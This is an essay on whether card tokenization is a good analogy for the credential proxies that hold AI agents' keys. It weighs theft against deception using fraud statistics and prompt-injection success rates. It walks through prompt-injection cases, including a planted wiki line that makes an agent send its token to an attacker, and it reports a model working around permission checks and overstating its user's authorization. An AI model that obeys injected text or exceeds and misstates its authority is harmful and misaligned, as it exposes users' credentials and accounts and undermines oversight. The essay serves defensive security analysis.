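# How far the payment tokenization analogy holds for AI agent credentials

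## Card tokens, agent placeholders and the argument that links them

Tokenization replaces a sensitive piece of data with a substitute that is of little use to a thief. Card companies use it so that online shops can charge a customer's card without keeping the card number. Software companies have begun to use a similar technique for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides on the next step and ordinary software carries it out. An agent that sorts mail or edits code has to log in to services that other companies run, so it needs a credential, which is data that a system accepts as proof of identity or authority. Card numbers, passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to one another are all credentials. With this technique, the agent holds only a placeholder, a worthless string that stands in for the real credential. A separate program outside the agent's reach, the credential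 proxy, replaces the placeholder with the real credential as each request goes out.

Some of the engineers who built these proxies named them after card tokenization or used it to explain them. Card payments became safer when merchants stopped holding card numbers, so agents should become safer when they stop holding keys, if the analogy is close enough. Its closeness depends on what happens in each system between the first request and the final approval.

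### One online card payment

An ordinary online card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer), a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the bank that gave the customer the card (the issuer). The acquirer submits the payment, the network carries the request to the issuer, and the issuer approves or declines it. Merchants used to send the card number itself through this chain, and many kept a copy for the customer's next visit. Anyone who broke into such a merchant's systems could take the numbers and spend with them elsewhere.

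A payment token stands in for a card number under set restrictions. EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2024), a short introduction from the card industry's technical standards body, gives the example of a token that works only on one device or at one merchant.

*EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2023), EMVCo's guide to use cases, describes how a shop that saves a customer's card gets a token for it. The customer types in the card number, and the shop forwards it to a token service provider, a company that creates tokens on behalf of issuers. The provider asks the issuer to verify the customer. If the issuer approves, the provider creates a token, records which card number it belongs to in a protected database called the token vault, and sends the token to the shop. The shop stores the token and keeps no copy of the card number, although the number passed through its systems once.

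When the customer comes back to buy something, the payment runs as follows:

1. At checkout the customer picks the saved card, which the shop's site shows by its last four digits.
2. The shop fetches the token from its own storage and sends it to its bank in a request for approval.
3. The shop's bank passes the request, token included, to the card network.
4. A tokenization platform confirms that the token belongs to the shop that sent it, looks up the card number in the vault and puts the number into the request.
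5. The issuer receives the request with the real card number and approves or declines it.
6. The answer travels back along the same route, and the token takes the number's place again before the answer reaches the shop.

The token can be converted back to the card number at different points. *EMV Tokenization for all devices, channels, and payment use-cases*, from the payment technology supplier Thales, places the conversion just before the request goes to the issuer. EMVCo also documents a variation in which the network delivers the token to the issuer, which converts it in its own systems. Both conversions happen on the banks' side, well after the request has left the shop.

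Tokens are also easier to replace than cards. If a customer loses a phone that holds a token, the provider can delete that token and issue another for the new phone without changing the card or its number. Tokens also keep card numbers out of some of a merchant's systems, so fewer of those systems may fall under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, the industry's demanding rules for handling card data. Tokens seem to be widely used. In *Tokenization Shields Merchants, Issuers as AI Agents Start to Shop*, Francois Chaffard, an executive at Thales, which sells the technology, told PYMNTS that tokens secure more than half of transactions in key markets.

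The part of the card system most like what agent builders now use is a kind of token that never reaches the card network. A merchant can hire a vault company to store its customers' card numbers. The vault company gives the merchant strings that mean nothing to anyone else, and replaces them with the real numbers before a request reaches the banks. *Creating card tokens*, developer documentation from Increase, a company that offers banking services through software, describes an example. A business puts a reference to a stored card in the card-number field of a web request and sends the request to a proxy run by Basis Theory, a vault company. The proxy fills in the real number and forwards the request to Increase.

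### API keys, OAuth tokens and scopes

Agents do much of their work through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program request data or actions from another. The service receiving a request has to determine whose account it concerns and whether to allow it.

The simplest proof is an API key, a long secret string that the service gives a customer and the customer's programs attach to every request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classes static API keys as bearer secrets, which means that anyone who has the key can use it, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent's requests from those an attacker has inserted.

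An OAuth token is a credential that a service issues to an application after a user agrees to let the application act on the user's account. For example, someone who wants a scheduling app to work with Google Calendar logs in to Google and approves the app's request. Google then gives the app a token, and the app never handles the user's password. A token can carry scopes, which are labels that limit the kinds of action it permits. One token might allow an app only to read a calendar, while another might also allow it to add and delete events. A credential's authority is the full set of actions it permits.

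OAuth tokens can also expire quickly. For this reason, *API Key Security for AI Agents* (2025), published by Auth0, which sells login software, recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens over static keys. But a plain OAuth token is still a bearer secret, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

Developers have tended to leave these secrets where an agent can read them. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, many toolkits for building agents guide developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings on the machine where the agent runs. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of securing a fleet of healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in start-up scripts, project folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could open. *Agent Authenticator* (2026),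 which proposes a hardware-based replacement, calls the usual agent credentials "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", meaning that they are available in the agent's environment, can be copied out and used by anyone who has them, and grant too much access.

This habit would matter less if agents took instructions only from their users. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone other than its user. In an example from ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial for agent developers, an agent has the access token for a company wiki in its environment. It opens a wiki page where an attacker has planted a line telling it to run a command before continuing. The command sends the token to the attacker's website as part of a web address. The model treats the line as an instruction, and the agent runs the command with the same tools it uses for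 real work, so this triggers no alarm.

Infisical, which sells software for guarding secrets, argues in *Credential Brokering 101* that agents break an assumption behind older secrets managers. These products give a secret to a program on the assumption that the program is predictable and that nobody can talk it into giving the secret away. That is true of a billing program but not of an agent that acts on whatever text it takes in, so Infisical concludes that the secret should never reach the agent.

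### One agent API call

Infisical's guide follows a single request to GitHub, the code-hosting service. The agent's machine holds the string `__GITHUB_TOKEN__`, which would be harmless on a billboard. The real token sits with the credential proxy on a different machine. Suppose that a user asks the agent for a list of open bug reports:

1. The model proposes a call to GitHub's API. The software around the model turns the proposal into a web request and puts the placeholder in the header where a token belongs.
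2. The network settings on the agent's machine send the request to the credential proxy instead of straight to GitHub.
3. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do so because the operator has installed the proxy's own certificate on the agent's machine, which makes that machine accept the proxy as the far end of the encrypted connection.
4. The proxy confirms which agent is calling and checks the destination against its rules.
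5. The proxy finds the placeholder, replaces it with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over a fresh encrypted connection.
6. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request, checks the token and replies. The reply passes back through the proxy to the agent, where the model reads it and decides what to do next.

The destination check matters as much as the swap. Without it, an attacker who controlled the agent could address a request to their own server, and the proxy would deliver the real token there. The pkg.go.dev documentation for a proxy written by the cloud company Fly.io describes a variant in which the chosen server echoes each request back, so the secret arrives in the reply. To prevent this, Fly.io lets the owner of a secret list the hosts that may receive it.

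Products differ in the details. In Docker's *Credentials*, the documentation for a system that runs agents in sealed-off environments, the agent finds a dummy value such as `proxy-managed` in place of a key, which satisfies programs that check whether a key exists. ZenML's demonstration uses no placeholder. The request leaves the agent without a credential, and the proxy adds one. In the healthcare deployment, the proxy runs in a companion container next to each agent and also limits the rate and size of requests. The security benefit is the same in each case. *Caging the Agents* says that an attacker who takes over the agent "gains access to the proxy interface, not the raw credentials".

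The parts of the two systems line up roughly like this:

| | Card payment | Agent API call |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority is at stake | The cardholder's | The user's, or that of the company running the agent |
| Real credential | Card number | API key or OAuth token |
| Substitute | Payment token | Placeholder |
| Who holds the substitute | Merchant | Agent |
| Who swaps it back | Token service provider, on the banks' side | Credential proxy, on the agent operator's side |
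| Who accepts or refuses the request | Issuer | The service behind the API |

Payment tokens and agent placeholders differ in who runs the swap. The banks' side creates payment tokens and converts them, so the card system as a whole is built to handle them. With a placeholder, the agent's operator makes it up and runs the proxy, and GitHub plays no part. The pattern has spread so fast because it works with any service that accepts a key over the web and requires no changes to that service. In this respect, a placeholder is more like the vault company's string than like a payment token.

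### Where the comparison came from

The clearest early statement of the argument is *Tokenized Tokens*, a July 2023 essay by Ben Toews of Fly.io that is not about AI. It describes the company's main web application, which had grown large and accumulated other companies' secrets. Fly.io trusted that application less than any other part of its systems. Storing the secrets in a separate vault helped only partly, because the application still had to read a bearer token to use it, so an attacker who could run code in the application could read the token too. Another option was to write a small trusted service for each kind of secret, which was safe but tedious.

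Fly.io wrote one general proxy instead and called it Tokenizer. Tokenizer holds a private key. When a secret arrives, Fly.io encrypts it with the matching public key, and the application keeps only the encrypted version, which it cannot read. To call an outside service, the application sends its request and the encrypted secret through Tokenizer, which decrypts the secret and writes it into the request. Toews called this "pretty similar to how payment processors tokenize payment card information, hence the name".

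The essay makes a modest claim about how secrets are handled. The advantages it lists also concern handling: far less code can touch a secret, and the code that can is small enough to audit.

Fly.io applied the idea to language models in April 2025, in *Our Best Customers Are Now Robots*, an essay on the growing share of its business that came from AI coding tools. The essay discusses people who want an AI to sort their mail but do not want to give an AI company their Google login. Fly.io argues that a tokenized OAuth token lets them "decouple access to your mail spool from persistent access to your account". The model gets a placeholder, and an isolated machine with no model on it swaps in the real token.

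In *The Case for Using Tokenization to Power Your AI Commerce Platform* (2025), Very Good Security, a large card-vault company, considers how an agent could book a holiday and pay for it. An agent that stored card numbers would fall under the card industry's data rules, which are costly to follow, so the company proposes that the agent hold a token and pass it to the merchant or the merchant's payment processor. This is hardly an analogy, because the secret is still a card number and the payment still goes through the banks. The only change is that the agent joins the parties that handle the payment.

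By 2026 programmers were drawing the link in passing. In *Show HN*, guyb3 (2026) presented OneCLI, a credential proxy for agents, on the forum Hacker News. One commenter, captn3m0, replied that the problem was not specific to agents and that such proxies had always existed, citing Fly.io's Tokenizer. Another, inssein, likened OneCLI to Very Good Security's main product, except that the latter is mostly about card data. The vocabulary of card tokenization had also carried over to agents. Google Cloud's *Tokenizing sensitive cardholder data for PCI DSS* defines card tokenization as substituting "a benign placeholder value", and *How to Apply Tokenization to AI Agents*, from the access software vendor hoop.dev, defines it for agents as swapping the secret for "a reversible placeholder".

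The technique is now close to standard advice. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a proxy outside the agent's security boundary and notes that it can also log every request and restrict the agent to approved addresses. Infisical lists versions from Vercel and Cloudflare, and NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026) describes one for the keys an agent uses to reach its model provider. Few of these documents mention cards, and their writers would probably defend the proxy without comparing it to card tokenization.

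The analogy is still a good one. Merchants were numerous and unevenly secured, and they needed the card number only to get paid. Agents are also numerous, they constantly read text written by strangers, and they need a credential only to get a result from a service. In both cases, a specialist can hold the secret in one well-guarded place and give everyone else a substitute that isn't worth stealing. Infisical points out that a company may run thousands of short-lived agents, and that without a proxy each one is another place from which a credential can leak.

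### The argument in six premises

Two conclusions can be drawn from this comparison. The first is that an agent without a key cannot leak the key, which the design makes very nearly true as long as the proxy is secure. The second is that because tokens made it reasonably safe to let thousands of merchants charge a card, placeholders will make it reasonably safe to let agents act on an account. People who use the card comparison to reassure a customer or a security department need the second conclusion, which depends on more than replacing the credential with a substitute. Card payments also have backstops, protections that work after a system has accepted the credential.

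Spelled out, the ambitious argument needs six premises. The sections that follow test them in turn.

1. **The danger is theft of the secret, not deception of its holder.** A substitute defeats a thief who copies it and tries to use it elsewhere. It does nothing about a request that the rightful holder sends at a stranger's prompting. For the lesson of cards to carry over, theft has to be the main way in which an agent's credentials cause harm.

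2. **The credential permits one narrow kind of action.** A card number exists to request payments. The argument treats an API key or an OAuth token as something of similar breadth, so that an operator can say in advance what the worst misuse would look like.

3. **It is possible to make a substitute worthless outside its place, amount or moment.** Payment tokens get much of their value from restrictions, such as a tie to one merchant. An agent's placeholder, or the credential behind it, would need limits that bite as hard.

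4. **An independent party sees each use and can refuse it.** The issuer rules on every card payment, usually with the help of fraud scoring, an automated estimate of how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. The issuer is neither the shop that sent the request nor a piece of the shop's software. Something comparable has to stand between an agent's request and its effect.

5. **It is possible to reverse a bad use.** A cardholder can dispute a payment and may get the money back through a chargeback, the forced return of a card payment from the merchant's side. The argument assumes some comparable way back from an API call.

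6. **The loss falls on a party able to prevent misuse.** Whoever pays for fraud has a reason to spend money on stopping it, and card rules divide the losses among banks, merchants and cardholders. With agents the bill could land on the user, the company that runs the agent, the developer of the model or the service that accepted the call, and the premise requires that it land on one that could have done something about it.

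## Stolen credentials and deceived holders

Premise 1 holds only if agents' credentials cause more harm when someone steals them than when someone deceives their rightful holders, because a substitute protects only against theft.

### Theft and deception in payments

British banks count these losses separately. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the country's banking trade body, classes a fraud as unauthorised if a third party makes the payment without the account holder's permission, and as push-payment fraud if a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending the money. The name comes from bank transfers, in which the payer's bank pushes money to the recipient, whereas in a card payment the merchant requests the money.

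The largest loss from theft is remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by mail order. It cost £423.5 million in 2025 across 3.2 million cases, an average of £132 per case, down from £300 in 2016. Payment tokens address this loss directly, because a token tied to one shop cannot be used at another.

Tokens have not ended card theft, partly because criminals can trick cardholders into helping them. UK Finance describes criminals who talk customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm a purchase. Some then use the code to add the victim's card to a phone wallet. Since a phone wallet normally holds a payment token, the criminal can end up with a genuine token that the card system created for the wrong person. This is still theft, even though it begins with deception, because the criminal makes the payments.

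In push-payment fraud, the victim makes the payment. People pay for goods that never arrive or put their savings into investments that do not exist, and they pass every identity check because they are who they claim to be. These frauds cost £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. The average loss across 248,070 cases was about £2,300, many times the average loss from a stolen card number.

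Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the trade body's figures for the first half of 2026, which continue the series:

| Period | Unauthorised fraud (£m) | Push-payment fraud (£m) | Push-payment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 783.8 | 420.7 | 35% |
| 2021 | 730.4 | 583.2 | 44% |
| 2022 | 726.9 | 485.2 | 40% |
| 2023 | 708.7 | 459.7 | 39% |
| 2024 | 744.2 | 484.0 | 39% |
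| 2025 | 703.4 | 576.4 | 45% |
| January–June 2026 | 343.5 | 316.0 | 48% |

The totals include money that banks later recovered or returned to victims. In early 2026, banks returned 65% of push-payment losses. Theft costs slightly less than it did in 2020, even though criminals attempt it more often. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. Deception costs more than it did in 2020, although push-payment losses fell for two years after 2021 before rising again.

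Figures for the European Economic Area look similar. According to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025), fraud on bank transfers came to €2.5 billion in 2024 and card fraud to €1.3 billion. Manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the transfer losses, which is about as much as the losses from all card fraud. The kind of fraud depends heavily on the payment method. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), drawing on the same official report, reports that in most card fraud the criminal issued the payment order directly, typically with stolen details.

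European rules usually require payers to prove their identity in two ways, which is called strong customer authentication. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), a press release issued with the European Central Bank, this requirement still works against the fraud it was designed for, but manipulation of payers needs new measures.

The success of card tokens is therefore evidence only that tokenization works against theft, which is the main problem in that part of the payment system. An agent under a prompt injection is more like a victim of push-payment fraud. In both cases, the authorized party sends the request and passes every identity check.

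### Theft from agents and their suppliers

Theft is a serious danger for agents too. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 23.8 million passwords, keys and similar secrets in code that programmers published on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. The count covers programmers of every kind, and some of the secrets may have been duplicates or no longer valid. But earlier academic work cited in the same paper found that many secrets leaked this way stayed valid long afterwards.

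Stolen credentials led to widespread data theft in a case from August 2025. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records, and each connection relied on an OAuth token. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, traces the theft to Salesloft itself, where intruders had access to the development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

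The thieves used the stolen OAuth tokens from August 8 to 18 to copy data out of Salesforce. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 Salesloft customers were affected. Google's investigators told the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) that the thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce's software. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid.

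One theft also led to others. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the thieves were after further credentials in the copied data, such as keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake. They also got into a few Google Workspace mailboxes that companies had linked to Drift, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift on August 20, which invalidated the old tokens, but its notice did not mention the theft. Google warned about it six days later.

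Placeholders could have helped a great deal here if the real tokens had been kept outside the systems that the intruders reached. The intruders would then have copied placeholders, which Salesforce would have rejected. But a credential proxy has to keep the real tokens somewhere, and intruders who broke into that store would have got the same tokens.

If the intruders had controlled the chatbot's software but not the proxy, they could have sent requests to Salesforce through the proxy, but only while they remained inside Salesloft's systems. Salesloft could have logged those requests, limited their rate and cut them off. The thieves actually had the tokens, so they could work from their own machines two months or more after the break-in, and they did not need to deceive the chatbot. Hiding the tokens would have prevented this theft or limited it, which is a substantial benefit.

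### The confused deputy

Computer scientists described the other failure long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the system designer Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold computer time to other companies.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging information could give the compiler the name of a file, and the compiler would write the information there. Tymshare also had the compiler record statistics on which features of the programming language people used. These statistics went in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

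The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

The compiler had a right to access that file that the customer lacked. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's authority to write output where the customer wanted it, and Tymshare's authority to write the statistics. It could not tell the operating system which authority it was using for a given file.

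The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could have refused the name BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and Tymshare would have had to update the compiler whenever it added one. Refusing all of SYSX would have blocked customers with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare then added a command that let a program state which of two authorities it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for BILL without already having that capability. Some current agent designs, which authorize a single operation at a time, build on this idea.

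The compiler held no password or key that the customer could have stolen. The operating system kept a record of the compiler's permission and applied it whenever the compiler made a request. An agent that holds only a placeholder is in much the same position.

If the agent that lists open bug reports on GitHub works on a public project, a stranger can file a report with text that makes the agent change the project's settings. The agent sends the request with the placeholder in it. The credential proxy confirms that the request comes from the right agent and is going to GitHub, then puts in the real token. GitHub checks that the token is valid and its scopes are sufficient, then makes the change. Neither the stranger nor the agent ever receives the token, and the proxy works correctly, as Tymshare's operating system did, but the stranger still gets the settings changed.

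In some ways the agent is more vulnerable than the compiler. The compiler took only a file name from a customer, so a customer could misdirect it only by choosing a bad one. An agent acts on the ordinary language it reads, which gives a stranger far more ways to misdirect it. The compiler also worked only for Tymshare's customers, whereas a bug report may come from someone unknown to everyone involved.

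Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, treat the confused deputy and token theft as separate threats with separate remedies. They summarize the confused deputy as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." One remedy, which they list only for theft, ties a token to the machine that received it, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere.

Dantuluri and Sundi also looked at four common ways of building agents, with the default settings. Three software frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, prevented neither threat. The fourth was the authorization standard of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools. The standard ties each token to one server, so they credit it with partial protection from theft, but they found no default protection against the confused deputy. The evidence is fairly thin, because they ran only LangGraph, with a script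 in place of the language model, and judged the others from code or documents. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents.

### A test of one credential vault

Kenney and colleagues estimate how much each threat shrinks when agents no longer hold credentials. They work for Corvic AI and tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. In this system, the agent's code gets the name of a connector instead of a placeholder. A connector is the vault's record of one outside service, its web address and the secret for using it. When the code sends a request to that address, the vault adds the secret to the outgoing request.

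The team ran two experiments on September 27, 2026, from inside the sealed-off environment where the agent's code runs. The code had a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in one experiment and for GitHub in the other. The researchers wrote down what should happen in each probe before they ran it.

The 16 probes covered seven control domains. Five tested whether the vault attached the credential only for the right host. Ten more, two per domain, covered environment variables, files on the machine, leaks to other hosts, the credential's visibility to the agent's own code, and access to the cloud provider's identity service. The last probe tested whether a permitted connection worked. If it failed, the other results would be meaningless, because an environment with no network connection would also leak nothing.

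All 16 probes had the expected result. GitHub identified the account behind a request even though the agent's code had supplied no credential. The researchers searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly keep credentials, and found none. They also sent requests to three services that repeat back what they receive, and no credential came back. The code had no connector for OpenAI's API, which rejected a request because it lacked a credential, so the vault had not sent the GitHub credential there.

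The connector for FRED did not work. FRED requires the key in the web address, but whoever set up the connector had configured the vault to put it in a header, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. This was scored separately from the 16 security probes, as a functional failure with a safe outcome, because nothing leaked. The vault therefore completed an authenticated request with only one of the two connectors. The failure also shows that a company can store a secret safely and still misconfigure how it is used.

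The team then rated eight threats with and without the vault. They scored each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, for a maximum of 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Theft of a credential by sending it to another host | 20 | 4 |
| Discovery of a credential where the agent's code runs | 20 | 4 |
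| Connector with too much authority | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores are the researchers' judgments, as they acknowledge, and the probes are much more relevant to some scores than to others. Several probes tested whether the credential could be found or the vault could be made to send it to the wrong host, so there is at least some evidence for the fall from 20 to 4 for theft across hosts. No probe tested whether an agent could be deceived, so the fall from 25 to 12 for prompt injection is a guess. The paper recommends measuring it by running a standard injection test against the vault.

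Some fall in the score for a deceived agent is reasonable, because the vault prevents an attacker from making the agent reveal its keys. The attacker can still make the agent use the connector. The score for a connector with too much authority falls only from 20 to 15 because, as the researchers explain, the vault does not narrow what the service allows, so a token that could delete data before can still delete it. These two threats have the highest remaining scores in an assessment by people with an interest in selling the vault.

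The experiments were also small. The researchers did not test redirected requests, OAuth token renewal or a permitted host that an attacker had taken over. They call the work a functional check and do not claim it certifies the product.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Most of the detailed public figures concern Anthropic's Claude models. In mid-2026, VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared what four companies had published. Anthropic had reported results for general tool use, coding, operating a computer and browsing the web. OpenAI had reported one score for connections to outside services, Meta's Llama models had results on one set of 97 tasks, and Google had published no results for Gemini 3. The 31 percent in the title is for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser.

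The rates in the table come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan and from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
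|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
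| | Browser, 129 scenarios | not given | 0% |

Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare because some measure the model alone, while others include the protections a company builds around it. Those protections can matter more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses*, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each browser setting, and 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, compared with 1.4% when Anthropic's improved safeguards were added.

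Even so, resistance to prompt injection is clearly improving. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model's safety as an agent had improved most over Opus 4.8 in this area. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of such attacks.

### Whether better models will make deception rare

These figures support a fair objection to the points above about deception. If models become nearly immune to prompt injection, the main danger left will be theft, which placeholders deal with. Premise 1 would then become true. A company can also retrain a model and give every user the improved version at once, which nobody can do for bank customers who answer calls from fraudsters.

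The objection is strong enough that nobody should assume the rates of early 2026 will persist. But a low rate per attack can still mean many successes, because attackers can try again. Gray Swan measured a success rate against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which at 4.7% gives 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were lower, so the attempts were not independent, and attacks seem to have failed in some situations however often the attacker tried.

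The same reasoning applies to the newer figures. If real attacks resembled Gray Swan's general test and someone made 15 attempts against each of 1,000 agents running on Opus 5, the attacks would succeed against about 20 of them. An attacker can also target the kinds of task where a model is weaker. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface, most attacks succeeded after enough attempts. Some agents also run on less resistant models. In late 2025, The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for rivals of Opus 4.5, though newer models have since replaced those rivals.

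Prompt injection is only one form of deception. UK Finance divides push-payment fraud into two kinds. In one, the victim means to pay a genuine recipient and a criminal diverts the money, for example by sending false account details for a house deposit. In the other, the money goes where the victim meant it to, but the recipient was lying about the goods or the investment. Diverted payments made up more than half of push-payment losses in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. Losses to lying recipients rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Banks can catch some diverted payments by checking that the recipient's name matches the account, but this does not help when the recipient is who they claim to be.

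Prompt injection resembles the diverted payment, because the agent stops doing its user's task and does a stranger's. A better model can notice this, since it can read both the user's request and the stranger's text. But an agent may also be deceived while faithfully following its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask it to order from the cheapest reliable supplier, and the supplier's website might be a fraud. Or a message might ask it to share a file and falsely say that the manager has approved. Obedience to the user doesn't help if nothing the agent can read exposes the lie. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of Anthropic's system card, suggests that this weakness can persist even as models get better at resisting prompt injection. It notes that Mythos 5.1 resists prompt injection better than earlier models, but has a relative weakness for accepting claims of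 authorization that it cannot verify.

An agent can also exceed its authority without being deceived. The same review reports that Mythos 5.1 showed signs of working around faulty permission checks to finish a task, in some cases by overstating what its user had authorized. A placeholder doesn't prevent this either, because the agent is the rightful holder and the proxy will fulfill its requests.

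OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Dantuluri and Sundi conclude, "Security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security." This is a sensible rule for designing the system around the model, where an engineer can ask what happens when the model is hijacked. It is too strict as a general rule, since most protections only reduce risk, and a reduction from 5.5% to 2.0% prevents real harm.

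Premise 1 is therefore unproven, and probably false, as a general claim about agents. Nobody seems to publish loss totals for agent credentials that would show whether theft or deception costs more. In British payments, deception now accounts for nearly half the losses, even though banks stop most attempts at theft. A company that has hidden its keys from its agents behind a secure proxy has dealt with thefts like the one at Salesloft. It should still expect an agent to misuse a credential occasionally, and the harm will depend on what the credential permits.

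## One kind of action or many: what each credential permits

A card number permits one kind of action, requesting money from an account. The harm a request can do depends on only a few of its fields: merchant, amount, currency and time. Premise 2 is that an agent's credential is similarly narrow.

### The worst case for a card token and a GitHub token

Let *A* be the set of everything someone could do with a credential, including any series of requests, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm from doing *a*. The worst case is the greatest harm in the set:

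*W* = max *h*(*a*), over all *a* in *A*

Suppose a payment token works at only one grocery shop and has a total limit of $200. Everything in *A* is then a payment or a series of payments to that shop, and the harm is the sum paid. No series can exceed $200, so *W* = $200. If the limit applied to each payment instead, ten payments could take $2,000, and only the account's balance or credit limit would cap the loss. The calculation doesn't depend on who misuses the token, because a thief, a dishonest shop and a deceived agent would all face the same limit.

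A developer might give the agent that lists bug reports on GitHub a personal access token, a secret that works in place of a password. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* tells people who want to reach their repositories (stores of code) from the command line to select the `repo` scope. Older tokens, which GitHub calls classic, work on every repository the user can access. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* lists more than 30 scopes. The table shows some of the more powerful ones and one way an attacker might misuse each.

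| Scope | What it permits | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| `repo` | Read and change code in public and private repositories; manage collaborators | Copy private code or sabotage a product |
| `delete_repo` | Delete repositories that the user administers | Destroy a project |
| `write:packages` | Publish software packages | Send malicious software to everyone who installs the package |
| `write:public_key` | Add login keys to the user's account | Keep access through a new key |
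| `workflow` | Add or change scripts that GitHub runs automatically | Run code with another token, which may have different scopes |
| `admin:org` | Manage an organization's teams and members | Admit an outsider or remove the real staff |

A token never exceeds the powers of the user who created it, but a senior developer may have all of these powers.

*W* is hard to estimate for a token with these scopes because the harms have no common unit. One misuse leaks secrets, another destroys work and a third infects strangers' computers. The amount of harm also depends on facts that can't be learned from the scope, such as whether a private repository contains a student exercise or a bank's source code. The set *A* may not be fixed either, because `write:public_key` and `workflow` can be used to obtain other credentials with their own permissions. GitHub limits this in one case. If a user deletes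 a personal access token, GitHub also deletes any deploy keys (login keys for a repository) created with it.

A company could still estimate the dollar cost of each misuse, as insurers do for other risks. But GitHub has no mechanism to keep the loss within that estimate, whereas the card system can decline a payment that would take the total past $200.

Deciding which of two credentials is less powerful can be difficult. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) studied the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Xu counted one grant as smaller than another only if the larger grant permitted everything the smaller one did and more. An agent that needs to read project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, could use either of two grants. One covers 286 kinds of request across 10 services and includes the power to change BigQuery data. The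 other covers 565 kinds across 27 services but is read-only. Neither is smaller by Xu's definition, because each permits requests that the other doesn't. A company that fears damage to its data should probably choose the read-only grant, while one that fears leaks might prefer the grant that reaches fewer services.

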